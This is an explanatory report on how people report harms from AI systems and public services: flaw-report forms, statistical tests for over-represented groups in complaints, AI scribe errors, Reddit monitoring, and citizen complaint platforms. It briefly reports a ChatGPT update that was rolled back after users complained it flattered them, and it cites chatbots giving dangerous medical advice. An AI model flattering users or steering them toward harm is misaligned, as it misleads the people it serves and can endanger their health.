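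### Complaints that AI helped to write

Until recently, writing a plausible technical complaint took some knowledge and effort, which kept many bad ones away. AI has removed this barrier. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20 per cent of that year's submissions were worthless AI-written text. Only about 5 per cent of all submissions described a real flaw.

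Three or four people reviewed each submission, each spending at least half an hour on it. At those rates, the team spent at least 30 hours for every real flaw. AI text was only part of the problem, because most submissions were wrong but not obviously machine-written.

The team began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and threatened to ban anyone who sent junk. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying rewards, which removed the financial incentive to send reports that were unlikely to be right. Most channels for reporting harm don't pay reporters, so they are less likely to attract speculative reports than a scheme that offers compensation would be.

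AI can also find real faults. In 2025 a researcher sent the curl team a long list of possible bugs found with the help of AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Models have become much better at this since, so a channel that rejected everything written with AI would now lose some of its best reports. But even accurate reports take time to check, and a small team can receive more than it can handle.

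The case for drafting help is stronger for ordinary complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI had written or substantially edited about 18 per cent of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. *Enhancing Human Persuasion With Large Language Models* (Shin and Kim, 2023) found that complaints to the same agency that were probably AI-assisted were more likely to win relief from the company. But people who use AI may also have stronger cases or be more persistent, so the writing may not explain the whole difference.

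Drafting help lowers C, the effort of complaining, in the formula for deciding whether to report, R = P × B − C. It brings in people who stayed silent because they write poorly or don't speak the official language, but also people with very weak complaints who previously wouldn't have bothered. Reviewers can't screen out the weak complaints by judging the prose, since both groups now send fluent letters.

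A reporting form can ask for facts that are easy to check, such as the date, the decision letter and the reference number, in separate boxes from the story. A person with a real complaint usually has some of these, and software can quickly reject a reference number that doesn't exist. The form could also ask for a few sentences in the person's own words, in any language, because a drafting tool may add details the person never mentioned. Requiring documents would shut out people who have none, so a missing document should lower a report's priority rather than end the case.

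### What makes a report about an AI fault checkable

A report such as "The chatbot told my son to stop taking his medicine" may be true and serious, but nobody can investigate it without knowing which chatbot it was, when the conversation happened and what the boy had asked. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems. The idea comes from software security, where researchers have long sent companies structured reports of weaknesses.

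The form has fields for the system and its version, when the flaw appeared, the session, what happened and the policy that the behaviour seems to break. It includes further questions about the harm if someone has already suffered any. Reporters can remain anonymous. Longpre and colleagues designed the form mainly for people who test AI systems, and a worried parent is unlikely to know a model's version. A report button inside the product could fill in most of these fields automatically.

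Each detail answers a question that an investigator would otherwise get stuck on:

| Detail | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Full transcript | An earlier message may have asked the chatbot to play a character or give a shocking answer |
| Model version | The company may have replaced the model while keeping the product's name |
| Date and time | The company can look for the conversation in its logs, if it hasn't deleted them |
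| Settings | Memory, web search or custom instructions may have changed the answer |

Even with all of this, an investigator who types the same question may get a harmless answer. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. The company may also have changed its hidden instructions to the model, or the chatbot may have drawn on a web page that has since changed.

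If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 2 per cent of the time, an investigator who asks it once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. After 50 tries, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer is still 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, and it takes 149 tries to bring this below 5 per cent. Yet if a million people asked the question, the model would give about 20,000 dangerous answers. Closing a case after one failed attempt to repeat the fault would therefore usually be a mistake.

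The original record of a conversation is better evidence than an attempt to reproduce it. But a screenshot is easy to fake, and a user can edit a copied transcript. The company can verify either by comparing it with its own log of the session, if it still has the log and the investigator can trust the company to search honestly. A report button could save a sealed copy of the conversation when the user presses it, with the user's consent. The company would then keep detailed records only of reported conversations, and an outside investigator could request the copy by case number without learning the reporter's name.

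## Finding a pattern in many individual reports

A saved transcript can prove that a chatbot told one boy to stop taking his medicine, but it can't show whether the chatbot gives many people the same advice, or gives it to teenagers more often than to adults. To find out, someone has to collect many reports about the same chatbot and compare them.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose looking for patterns in individual reports continuously. In aggregated individual reporting, people report their own experiences with one AI system, and an organisation combines the reports as they arrive to learn how the system behaves. The organisation also states which results will make it act. For example, a hospital might promise to warn its doctors about a note-taking program if their reports show that it often gets medication schedules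 wrong.

Most existing channels lack at least one of these features. The AI Incident Database covers every AI system instead of just one. The US consumer-finance complaint system is designed mainly to get each customer an answer. Dai and colleagues knew of no public channel for AI in mainstream use that met their full definition.

One model for finding patterns in individual reports is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a register of suspected side effects that two federal health agencies run. It takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory reports from manufacturers and health professionals. A single case of heart inflammation after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, because people also get the condition without being vaccinated. Officials therefore look for suspected side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and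 then investigate them.

An AI system's maker can do the most with such reports. OpenAI knows when it changed ChatGPT, can check a complaint against other conversations, and can restore an earlier version, as it did in April 2025 after users complained that an update flattered them. But a maker can keep embarrassing findings to itself. A hospital that buys an AI product can press the supplier for changes and tell staff when not to use it, but can't rewrite the product itself. An outside body, such as a charity or a regulator, often has only the reports to go on and has to apply pressure through the press or the courts. Charities also run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped drivers find errors in their pay, no longer exists.

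### Testing whether one group suffers more harm

Some harms are visible only when someone compares groups. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a statistical test for this, which works as follows:

1. List the groups to compare, such as men aged 18 to 29, and find each group's share of the system's users.
2. Choose a number β (beta), which sets how over-represented a group must be among the reports to cause concern.
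3. After every report, recalculate each group's share of all reports so far.
4. Flag a group once there is strong evidence that its share of reports is more than β times its share of users.

A group may send more than its share of reports because the system harms it more or because its members are readier to report. As in the earlier formula for expected reports, the two effects multiply:

over-representation = relative risk × relative readiness to report

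Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If over-representation is at least β, and the group's ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average ratio, then:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply to a lender, and 1,000 of them belong to one group. The lender wrongly refuses 500 applicants, or 5 per cent, and receives 200 complaints, or 0.4 per wrongful refusal. The group sends 35 of the complaints, or 17.5 per cent, but makes up only 10 per cent of applicants. If its members send at most 0.5 complaints per wrongful refusal (1.25 times the average), then at least 70 of them were wrongly refused. That is 7 per cent of the group, or 1.4 times the overall rate.

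But if b is 2, the group may be sending 0.8 complaints per wrongful refusal. Its 35 complaints could then come from about 44 refusals, fewer than the 50 expected at the average rate. The bound falls to 1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875, so we cannot tell from the test whether the group is worse off.

The value of b must come from outside the reports, such as from a survey or a check of randomly chosen cases. An analyst who guesses b can get almost any answer. The value also covers false reports, because the ratio counts every report the group sends.

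### Why repeated testing needs a higher threshold

A standard statistical test with an error level of 10 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm when run once. Ten independent tests have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9^10). Checks after successive reports use mostly the same data, so the chance grows more slowly, but with enough checks a false alarm becomes almost certain. A reporting channel receives reports for years, so its threshold has to allow for any number of checks.

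Dai and colleagues tried several versions of the test, and the one that worked best resembles a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 for each group and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users. If its true share is no higher than that, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is at most 1 in 100.

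The winnings needed to flag a group depend on the number of groups. With 29 groups and an overall error level of 10 per cent, the test flags a group once its £1 has grown to £290.

For a group with 10 per cent of users, a β of 2 sets the limit at 20 per cent of reports. At the largest bet the test allows, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends 20 per cent of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the group sends half the reports, the money will typically pass £290 after about 31 reports. The real test starts with no bet and adjusts the bet size as reports come in.

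The 10 per cent limit on errors applies only to conclusions about whether a group is over-represented among the reports. It does not cover errors caused by using the wrong value of b.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues applied the test to reports of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order the US register received them. With β at 2 and an error level of 10 per cent, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. With β at 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April. With β at 2, it also flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, although most of that age group could not yet get the vaccine.

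Young men did turn out to be the group most at risk, which researchers confirmed only in later studies. But the test was much easier because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that the register's staff could have found out where to look in doctors' case studies from early 2021. Those doctors had already done the hardest part, which was noticing the side effect.

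A wider search could test 1,000 side effects in 29 groups, which would raise the threshold from £290 to £290,000. Because the winnings multiply, reaching the new threshold would take only about 2.2 times as many reports if the group's share stayed the same. But a wider search would also find groups that simply report certain symptoms more readily, and a higher threshold wouldn't remove them.

Young men also get myocarditis more often than other people when no vaccine is involved. The test compares vaccinated groups only with one another, so it couldn't have shown alone that the vaccine was responsible, but its result was a good reason to start the studies that did show this.

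Dai and colleagues had no mortgage complaints to analyse, so they simulated them. They used 2019 data on 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They tried three assumptions about which refused applicants would complain, and ran each one 100 times with the complaints in random order. The table gives the average results for the betting version.

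| Who complains | Reports before first flag, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first flag, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test usually found groups that were worse off, even when most complaints came from people whom the lender had better reasons to refuse. When everyone complained, one group's ratio of reports to harms was 2.3 times the average, so a β of 1.8 guaranteed a relative risk of at least 0.78, but the groups the test flagged had an average relative risk of 1.89. A faster version was less reliable. In one setting, it stopped after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk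 of only 1.05.

These results are still too optimistic for real complaints. In the simulation, readiness to complain depended only on finances, so applicants with the same finances were equally likely to complain whatever their age or race. The complaint lines in Kansas City and New York suggest that real groups differ much more in how readily they complain. The simulated applicants also complained far more often than real people do. If 3 per cent of refused applicants complained, about the share of fraud victims who tell a government body, 519 reports would require about 17,000 refusals, and the 9,977 reports more than 330,000, which is more than all the applicants in the data.

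### Problems that nobody listed in advance

The test works only for known types of harm, but reports in people's own words can reveal new ones. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied Abridge's software, which listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes. Doctors at a large US hospital system could comment on each note inside the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the software for 50,123 appointments and left 467 written comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments.

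The researchers used a computer to group comments with similar meanings, removed 77 about topics such as layout or new features, and grouped the rest again. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5 per cent), was about medication errors, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for gradually reducing a medicine. Other comments said the software had left out discussions of the risks of surgery or recorded illnesses the patient didn't have.

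The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and seems to have come mostly from one sleep specialist, so it doesn't show that the software was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. Across the hospital system, 415 of the 470 doctors left no comments, and one left 151, almost a third of the total. Some of those 415 had probably corrected mistakes without reporting them.

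Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signs that certain errors happen, and don't estimate how often. The comments are still useful, because a hospital doesn't need to know the error rate to ask doctors to check doses in every note. The study ended with a list of errors. The team next aims to build an automatic system that would spot such problems as they arise, so that the hospital could pass them to the supplier or write guidance for its doctors.

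People also describe their experiences in places that weren't designed for reporting. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 people made on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Their software grouped the posts by topic without a preset list of topics.

Two topics began to take up a larger share of posts soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 per cent of the total in January 2023 to 3 per cent in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025.

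The researchers then tested whether someone watching the forum at the time could have noticed the rise in posts about therapy. Their monitoring method relearns the topics when the old ones no longer describe new posts well, and sends an alert when a topic's share of posts rises clearly more than 5 per cent above its earlier level. It would have sent an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024.

The alert would have given less advance warning than Dai and colleagues suggest. They place it months before OpenAI or the public seemed aware of the psychological effects, but OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance on GPT-4o in a safety document in August 2024, and the Washington Post had covered AI therapy four days before the alert. The alert would have added evidence that this use was growing.

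The date also depended on which topic was tested. The therapy topic that the software learned in March 2023 never produced an alert, but the one it learned in April 2024 did. The researchers chose which topics to test after they knew that therapy had become important. An analyst in 2024 might have been watching a different topic.

An increase in posts about a topic doesn't necessarily mean that harm is increasing. About a fifth of the posts about therapy also described ChatGPT helping, and some people posted about it because human therapists were too expensive. Reddit's users are younger, more male and better educated than the general population. The alert would have justified a survey or a review of conversations, but not a claim that ChatGPT was harming its users. The study was retrospective, so nobody acted on the alert. The team now runs a public website that applies the method to new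 posts every day.

### Recording ordinary use as well as complaints

Neither the doctors' comments nor the Reddit posts show how often a problem occurs per use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, dealt with this by collecting data from people who had nothing to report. Its browser extension, RegretsReporter, let volunteers flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately didn't define "regret". According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people took part and sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021.

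Only 1,662 of the volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* reported anything, but the others' viewing records helped establish how many videos were watched. The project's website lists 11.0 reported regrets per 10,000 videos watched in countries where English is the main language, and 17.5 in other countries. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but differences in reporting would fully explain it if volunteers in the non-English-speaking countries were 1.6 times as likely to report a bad video.

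Mozilla's most prominent finding was that 71 per cent of the reports concerned videos that YouTube's algorithm had recommended. On its own, this is not evidence against the algorithm, because YouTube says recommendations produce about 70 per cent of all viewing time. Mozilla's better evidence is that volunteers were 40 per cent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, though this may be partly because people who search for a video know what they are getting.

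Research assistants compared reported videos with YouTube's published rules. They estimated that 12.2 per cent should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. The other reports may describe real regrets, but YouTube could reasonably reply that its rules allowed those videos. Leaving "regret" undefined helped Mozilla find unexpected problems, but it made the total number of reports harder to use against the company.

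YouTube responded publicly to the report but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm because of it. The volunteers did make a second study possible, for which Mozilla collected 567,880,195 recommendations from 22,722 people. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* explains that the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The button sent YouTube a "dislike" for some people, used a different YouTube control for others, and did nothing for a comparison group.

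The most effective control, "don't recommend channel", prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, according to Engadget, while "dislike" prevented 12 per cent. The study is stronger evidence than the original reports because everyone in it had pressed the same button, so differences in readiness to complain matter much less.

FairFare, a tool for Uber drivers, went further and collected records of every trip, good or bad. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (*FairFare*, 2025) built it with a Colorado union that wanted to know what share of each fare Uber kept. Uber sets pay with an algorithm that drivers can't inspect. The researchers first suggested that passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain and Uber might then close their accounts. The final version copied the records from a driver's Uber account, with the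 driver's consent.

Forty-five drivers contributed data on 76,625 trips. Uber kept an average of 30 per cent of the fare, not counting tips. The researchers left out trips on which Uber lost money, so the true average was somewhat lower. Drivers who were asked to guess Uber's share of their own fares said 55 per cent on average, but the real figure for those drivers was 33 per cent. If the union had collected only complaints, it would probably have ended up with a badly exaggerated figure. The union recruited the 45 drivers as volunteers, so their trips may not have been typical.

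In June 2024 Colorado's governor signed a law that requires companies such as Uber to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The union had tried and failed to get a similar law passed the year before. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with "direct legislative impact", which is more than the evidence supports. Calacci and colleagues say they can't trace any wording in the law to their data. Their evidence comes from an interview with two union officials, who felt better prepared for negotiations. One of the researchers worked part-time for the union.

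The officials found extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber had kept at least 80 per cent, more useful than the average. This makes sense for a campaign, since an average of 30 per cent would have undercut what many drivers believed. A regulator would also need the average to know whether such trips were typical. FairFare kept growing after the law passed, and by late November 2024 more than 500 drivers across the United States had contributed data on over 800,000 trips.

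### Coordinated reports and publicity

People who want to damage a product can coordinate reports about it, as crowds do when they leave hostile reviews of a film they haven't seen. The betting test is easy to fool this way because it treats each report as independent evidence. In the earlier example, where the group has 10 per cent of users and β is 2, about eleven invented reports in a row from the group would be enough to flag the group. One person as persistent as the doctor with 151 comments could also trigger a flag without meaning any harm.

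A company could also use false reports to hide a real problem. Suppose the same group has sent 30 of the first 100 reports, three times its share of users. If the company adds 100 invented reports that appear to come from people outside the group, the group's share falls to 15 per cent, below the 20 per cent limit. Counting each person only once and accepting reports only from people who can show that they used the system would make both tricks harder.

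Honest publicity can have a similar effect. It does little damage if it makes everyone equally more likely to report, because each group's share of reports stays the same. But news that a vaccine may cause heart inflammation in young men will lead doctors to look for it especially in young men. Then b rises, and later reports are weaker evidence than those from before the news. An analyst should therefore analyze the two periods separately and be cautious about a group that the test flags only after the publicity.

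Posts on the Reddit forum surged in this way in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, rising from an average of 125 a day to about 700. Of 1,332 posts complaining about the change, at least 30 per cent involved emotional support or attachment, while OpenAI's researchers had put such uses at 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. The difference shows how strongly these users felt about losing the old model, but it can't be used to estimate how many people either model had harmed.

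### Unknown users and rare harms

The test also requires each group's share of users. The US government publishes such figures for vaccines and mortgages, though even these had gaps. Dai and colleagues had vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so they assumed that the proportion of men was the same at every age.

For most AI systems, outsiders don't know what share of users belongs to each group. If a group sends 24 per cent of the reports about a chatbot and an analyst believes it makes up 10 per cent of users, it appears to be over-represented by a factor of 2.4. If its true share is 15 per cent, the factor is 1.6. Even an accurate share can mislead, because a group whose members use the chatbot twice as much as other users has twice the exposure per person. The company could publish use by age and country, but it may not know its users' race or income. An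 outside body would need to survey users to fill those gaps.

Small groups are hard to protect even with perfect figures. Suppose two groups each send three times their share of reports, β is 2 and the threshold is £290. With the best possible bets, the test would flag a group with 10 per cent of users after about 200 reports from all users, and a group with 1 per cent after about 2,600. In both cases, roughly 60 to 80 of those reports would have to come from the group itself. A small language community, or people with a rare disability, might never send that many about one product.

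Waiting for a pattern does not work when the harm is rare and severe. If a chatbot's advice about mixing medicines kills four people, there may be only one or two reports, too few for a statistical test to detect a pattern. An organisation that runs a reporting channel therefore needs a separate rule for such harms, so that a single credible report is enough to start an investigation.

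## Why agencies acted on some citizen reports and ignored others

Even a clear pattern in the reports, or one credible report of a death, changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it. Complaint platforms for public services have a longer record than those for AI. Some led to repairs of most reported problems, while others collected thousands of reports without any problem being fixed.

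### Seven platforms out of 23

Peixoto and Fox (2016), in *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?*, compared 23 digital platforms, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, that let people complain about public services or say what they wanted from them. They rated a platform high if at least 50 per cent of reports led to action, medium if 20 to 50 per cent did, and low if fewer did. Where no such figure existed, they judged how far the platform had brought about the changes its organisers intended.

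Seven platforms scored high, four medium and twelve low. These examples give an idea of the range:

| Platform | Recorded response | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lungisa, Cape Town | 98% of complaints reported as solved | High |
| I Change My City, India | 51% of complaints resolved | High |
| Maji Matone, Tanzania | Action on 40% of reports | Medium |
| Check My School, Philippines | Response to 11% of reported problems | Low |
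| Huduma, Kenya | None of 3,000 reports resolved | Low |

The government either ran each of the seven high-scoring platforms or worked with the civil society group that did. Four of the six government-run platforms scored high, compared with three of the other 17. None of the five platforms aid donors set up scored above low. For six of the seven high-scoring platforms, people also acted offline to get a response. Lungisa's staff, for example, followed up complaints with the responsible department. At most half of the other 16 platforms had anything similar.

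Kenya's MajiVoice, a complaint system for water companies, links complaints especially closely to the people who do the repairs. It attaches each complaint to a work order, so managers can see whether anyone has dealt with it. A regulator also monitors how the companies respond and can start legal action if they miss quality standards. Customers made three-quarters of their complaints in person and less than 3 per cent by text message or online, so digital reporting played only a small part.

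Having many users did not guarantee a response. U-Report, a text-message polling service that UNICEF runs for young Ugandans, had more than 299,000 registered users, but an evaluation found no systematic evidence that it had affected policy. Publishing the reports didn't distinguish the high-scoring platforms either, since five of those seven published them, as did 13 of the other 16.

Janaagraha runs both I Change My City, which scored high, and I Paid a Bribe, which scored low, so the organisation's competence can't explain the difference. I Change My City connects to the government's existing complaint system, and most of its complaints are probably easier to resolve than an accusation of bribery.

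### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

The scores are rough. Many are based on figures from the organisations that ran the platforms, and a complaint that an agency marks as solved may not satisfy the person who made it. Rio de Janeiro's 1746 line reported solving 99 per cent of complaints, but only 74 per cent of users were satisfied. A participatory budgeting scheme in southern Brazil scored 100 per cent because state law put every winning proposal into the official budget, although the state had carried out only some of them.

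Even perfect scores couldn't show that working with the government caused agencies to respond. A city that already fixes its streetlights quickly has good reason to join a reporting site, because the site will make it look efficient. The site would then score high even if the city fixed the same lights as before. To measure the site's effect, we would need to know how many lights the city would have fixed without it.

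There are also too few cases to tell the explanations apart. Peixoto and Fox compared 23 platforms on about ten characteristics, and only seven scored high. They left out platforms with too little evidence to score, and they don't claim that the 23 are representative.

The researchers conclude, in line with the evidence, that complaint platforms have mostly helped managers who already wanted to solve problems, by showing them where the problems were, and have rarely made unwilling managers act.

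### 23,856 reports about Kampala's rubbish

Kampala's city authority seemed willing to receive residents' reports. It had already worked with researchers on the two experiments about how to keep residents reporting. *The Challenges of Using Citizen Reporting to Improve Public Services* (Buntaine, Hunnicutt and Komakech, 2021) describes a larger experiment that tested whether the reports improved rubbish collection.

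The researchers organised 50 residents in each of 100 neighbourhoods to send the authority weekly reports by text message. Their presentation, *Harnessing the Crowd to Improve Waste Services* (2018), says they chose these neighbourhoods at random from a sample of 200 and measured 800 informal rubbish piles that worried residents. If the reports improved the service, these piles should have shrunk in the neighbourhoods that sent them.

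The authority received 23,856 reports in nine months, but they had no significant effect on the piles. Low participation doesn't fully explain this. The residents sent about 12 per cent of the reports they could have sent if each of the 5,000 had reported once a week, which is a good rate for volunteers.

But 12 per cent is only about six reports per neighbourhood per week. A manager reading them couldn't tell whether the other 44 residents had nothing to complain about or just hadn't replied. The researchers drew on interviews with the authority's staff and their own part in building the system, and concluded that the information was inconsistent and didn't fit the way the authority made decisions. If one resident writes that the lorry never came and a neighbour writes that it did, the manager has to send someone to look, which is the expense the reports were supposed to save.

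The researchers suggest judging such schemes on four points: whether managers need the information in the reports, how much it would cost to find the failures another way, how good the data are, and how much the platform costs to run. By these standards, a more useful report would probably have named the collection point and the day of the missed collection, and included a photo of the pile. The authority could have compared it with the contractor's schedule and sent it to whoever directed the lorries. The experiment didn't test reports of this kind, so their effect is unknown.

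An AI regulator would have the same problem with thousands of messages saying only that a chatbot "gives bad advice".

### Public and private complaints about Chinese factories

In Kampala, residents gave the authority information it lacked. An experiment in China tested what complaints can do when officials already have the information. The Chinese government requires 24,620 major polluting plants to have automatic monitors, which publish the plants' emissions every hour. The local environmental agency and anyone else with an internet connection can therefore see each violation. Yet more than a third of the plants broke the limits in 2019.

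Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly divided the plants into three groups. From May to December 2020, volunteers from environmental groups responded to violations in two of them:

- For a seventh of the plants, volunteers posted a complaint on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local agency's official account.
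- For five-sevenths, they complained privately, by direct message, government website or hotline, or by phoning the company.
- For the remaining seventh, they did nothing.

The public and private complaints used almost the same words, so the main difference was who could see them. This table converts the estimated effects into violations per thousand days of a plant's operation:

| Treatment | Days in violation per 1,000 | Change |
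| --- | --- | --- |
| No complaint | 9.4 | |
| Private complaint | 7.1 | −24% |
| Public complaint | 3.6 | −62% |

Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent. Private complaints had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

A second experiment within the public group tested whether agencies responded more to visible posts. The researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise received less than one on average. The chance of a reply rose from 15.5 per cent to about 21 per cent. The replies were twice as long, and the chance that the agency documented an inspection rose by more than 60 per cent. The researchers measured whether officials did more, but not whether the extra likes reduced pollution.

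Officials told the researchers that they watched social media closely because several agency directors had lost their jobs over unrest about pollution. The researchers found less support for other explanations. The Weibo posts didn't prompt more complaints from other citizens. Threatening to take a private complaint to a higher level of government made no detectable difference, and several private complaints about the same violation seemed to achieve no more than one. In the published version, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) conclude that public complaints shifted officials' attention from economic growth towards preventing unrest.

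The researchers tested whether complaints only moved inspectors from one factory to another, leaving total pollution unchanged. They opened 95 per cent of plants to complaints in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Plants that nobody complained about didn't pollute more in the cities with more complaints. The air in those cities contained about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide, although this estimate is uncertain.

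This is the best evidence that public reports can change an agency's behaviour, but the complaints were far from typical. The monitors flagged 12,596 violations, and twelve graduate students spent four to five hours a day checking them and rejected more than half. The resulting complaints each named a company and cited the government's own data. During the same months, other citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints, and only 2 per cent were explicitly about violations by the monitored plants. Most described a bad smell or dirty water without saying where it came from, and the agencies' rules excuse them from handling complaints they can't connect to a source.

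The remedy was also unusually easy, because most large plants already had the necessary equipment and sometimes switched it off to save energy. An AI company that has to retrain a model may resist longer than a factory manager who only has to turn on a filter.

If ten bought likes can make an inspection more likely, a company could buy likes for complaints about its competitors. Inspectors would also neglect people whose complaints attract no attention, even if the harm they report is worse.

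### Deadlines, reminders and phone calls

Officials can also face pressure from inside the government. RosYama, a Russian website that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny launched in 2011, used formal complaints to create this pressure. A driver uploaded a photo of a pothole and marked its location, and the site drafted a complaint to the traffic police that cited the national standard for how large a hole may be. Russian law gives public bodies 30 days to answer a written complaint. If nobody had repaired the hole, the site could then draft a complaint to the prosecutor.

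RosYama does the legal work for the driver and leaves officials with a written record that a superior might ask about. However, the law sets a deadline for answering the complaint, not for fixing the road, so an official could meet it by sending a letter. The complaint also depends on a published standard that anyone can apply with a tape measure, and few standards like that exist for what a chatbot may tell a sick person. RosYama wasn't among Peixoto and Fox's 23 platforms, and even a count of filled potholes wouldn't show how many the road crews would have filled without the complaints.

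Indonesia's Lapor relied on the president's office to remind agencies to respond. People could report anything from an absent teacher to a damaged road by text message, app or social media. A unit in the president's office that monitored whether ministries were carrying out the government's plans passed each report to the responsible agency and followed up if the agency didn't reply.

Peixoto and Fox gave Lapor a low score because only 8 per cent of reports had received a response, according to its own team. The figure is about ten years old, and some of the unanswered reports may have been too vague to answer. Still, it shows that running a platform from the top of government doesn't guarantee replies. A central unit can remind a local education office about a missing teacher, but that office has to find a replacement.

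The government of Pakistan's Punjab province contacted people who had used public services instead of waiting for them to complain. When someone registered a property or visited a hospital, for example, officials recorded the person's phone number. The government then texted or called to ask about the service and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. By the time of Peixoto and Fox's study, it had made more than six million calls, and about 15 per cent of the people it called had responded.

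Asking people directly avoids much of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, because someone who would never look for a complaint form may still answer a question. The government also knows how many people used each office, so Punjab could compare the share of people reporting bribes at two offices, which I Paid a Bribe could not do. But the 85 per cent who didn't respond may have had different experiences. Officials also entered many false or incorrect phone numbers, and those who took bribes had the strongest reason to enter false ones.

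The calls led to about 6,000 administrative actions. Most were warnings, and only a few officials were suspended or lost their jobs. Civil service rules made tougher penalties difficult, and the public couldn't press for them because the government didn't publish the answers. Peixoto and Fox scored the programme as medium.

An electricity company in the Dominican Republic used a similar method and scored high. After dealing with complaints, it called a random sample of customers and used their answers to decide on staff bonuses and disciplinary action. Reported corruption fell by 70 per cent, according to the company. The comparison with Punjab still suggests that asking people directly works better when managers can reward or punish staff based on customers' answers.

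For AI, the same approach could reach people who don't know that a system harmed them. A regulator could check the files of a random sample of applicants a lender had refused, instead of waiting for one of them to suspect the lender's model. The regulator would need the power to demand a list of refused applicants, and a way to check that nobody had removed names that could cause trouble for the lender.

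### A US complaint system that makes companies answer

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank, lender or credit-reporting company to that company. The company generally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 in more complicated cases. A complaint can therefore get a wrong charge removed or a credit record corrected.

Companies may answer complaints without giving consumers any relief. In 2022 the Bureau analysed more than 700,000 complaints about the three largest credit-reporting companies. For one legally defined group of complaints, the share in which the companies reported giving relief had fallen from nearly 25 per cent in 2019 to less than 2 per cent. This happened even though the companies had a duty to answer, but the Bureau could see the fall in its complaint records and used them to criticise the companies publicly.

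Evidence that complaints lead to penalties is harder to find. Dai and colleagues, in their paper on aggregated reporting, say they know of no enforcement action that arose from the database. The Bureau has long said that its staff use complaints when deciding which companies to examine and investigate. Both statements could be true, because examinations are confidential, so a complaint could lead to one without outsiders knowing, and an investigation that begins with complaints will usually end in a case built on the company's own documents. The lack of a known example is therefore only weak evidence that complaints had no effect. The Bureau's statement is also weak evidence that they had one, since it doesn't show that any case would have gone differently without them.

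The Bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). The Bureau blamed the increase on social media influencers and credit-repair firms, which charge people to dispute entries in their credit records. In June 2026 it announced an overhaul of its complaint portal. If the Bureau is right about the cause, the increase is weak evidence that companies treated customers worse, and people with serious complaints now have to compete with millions of others for attention.

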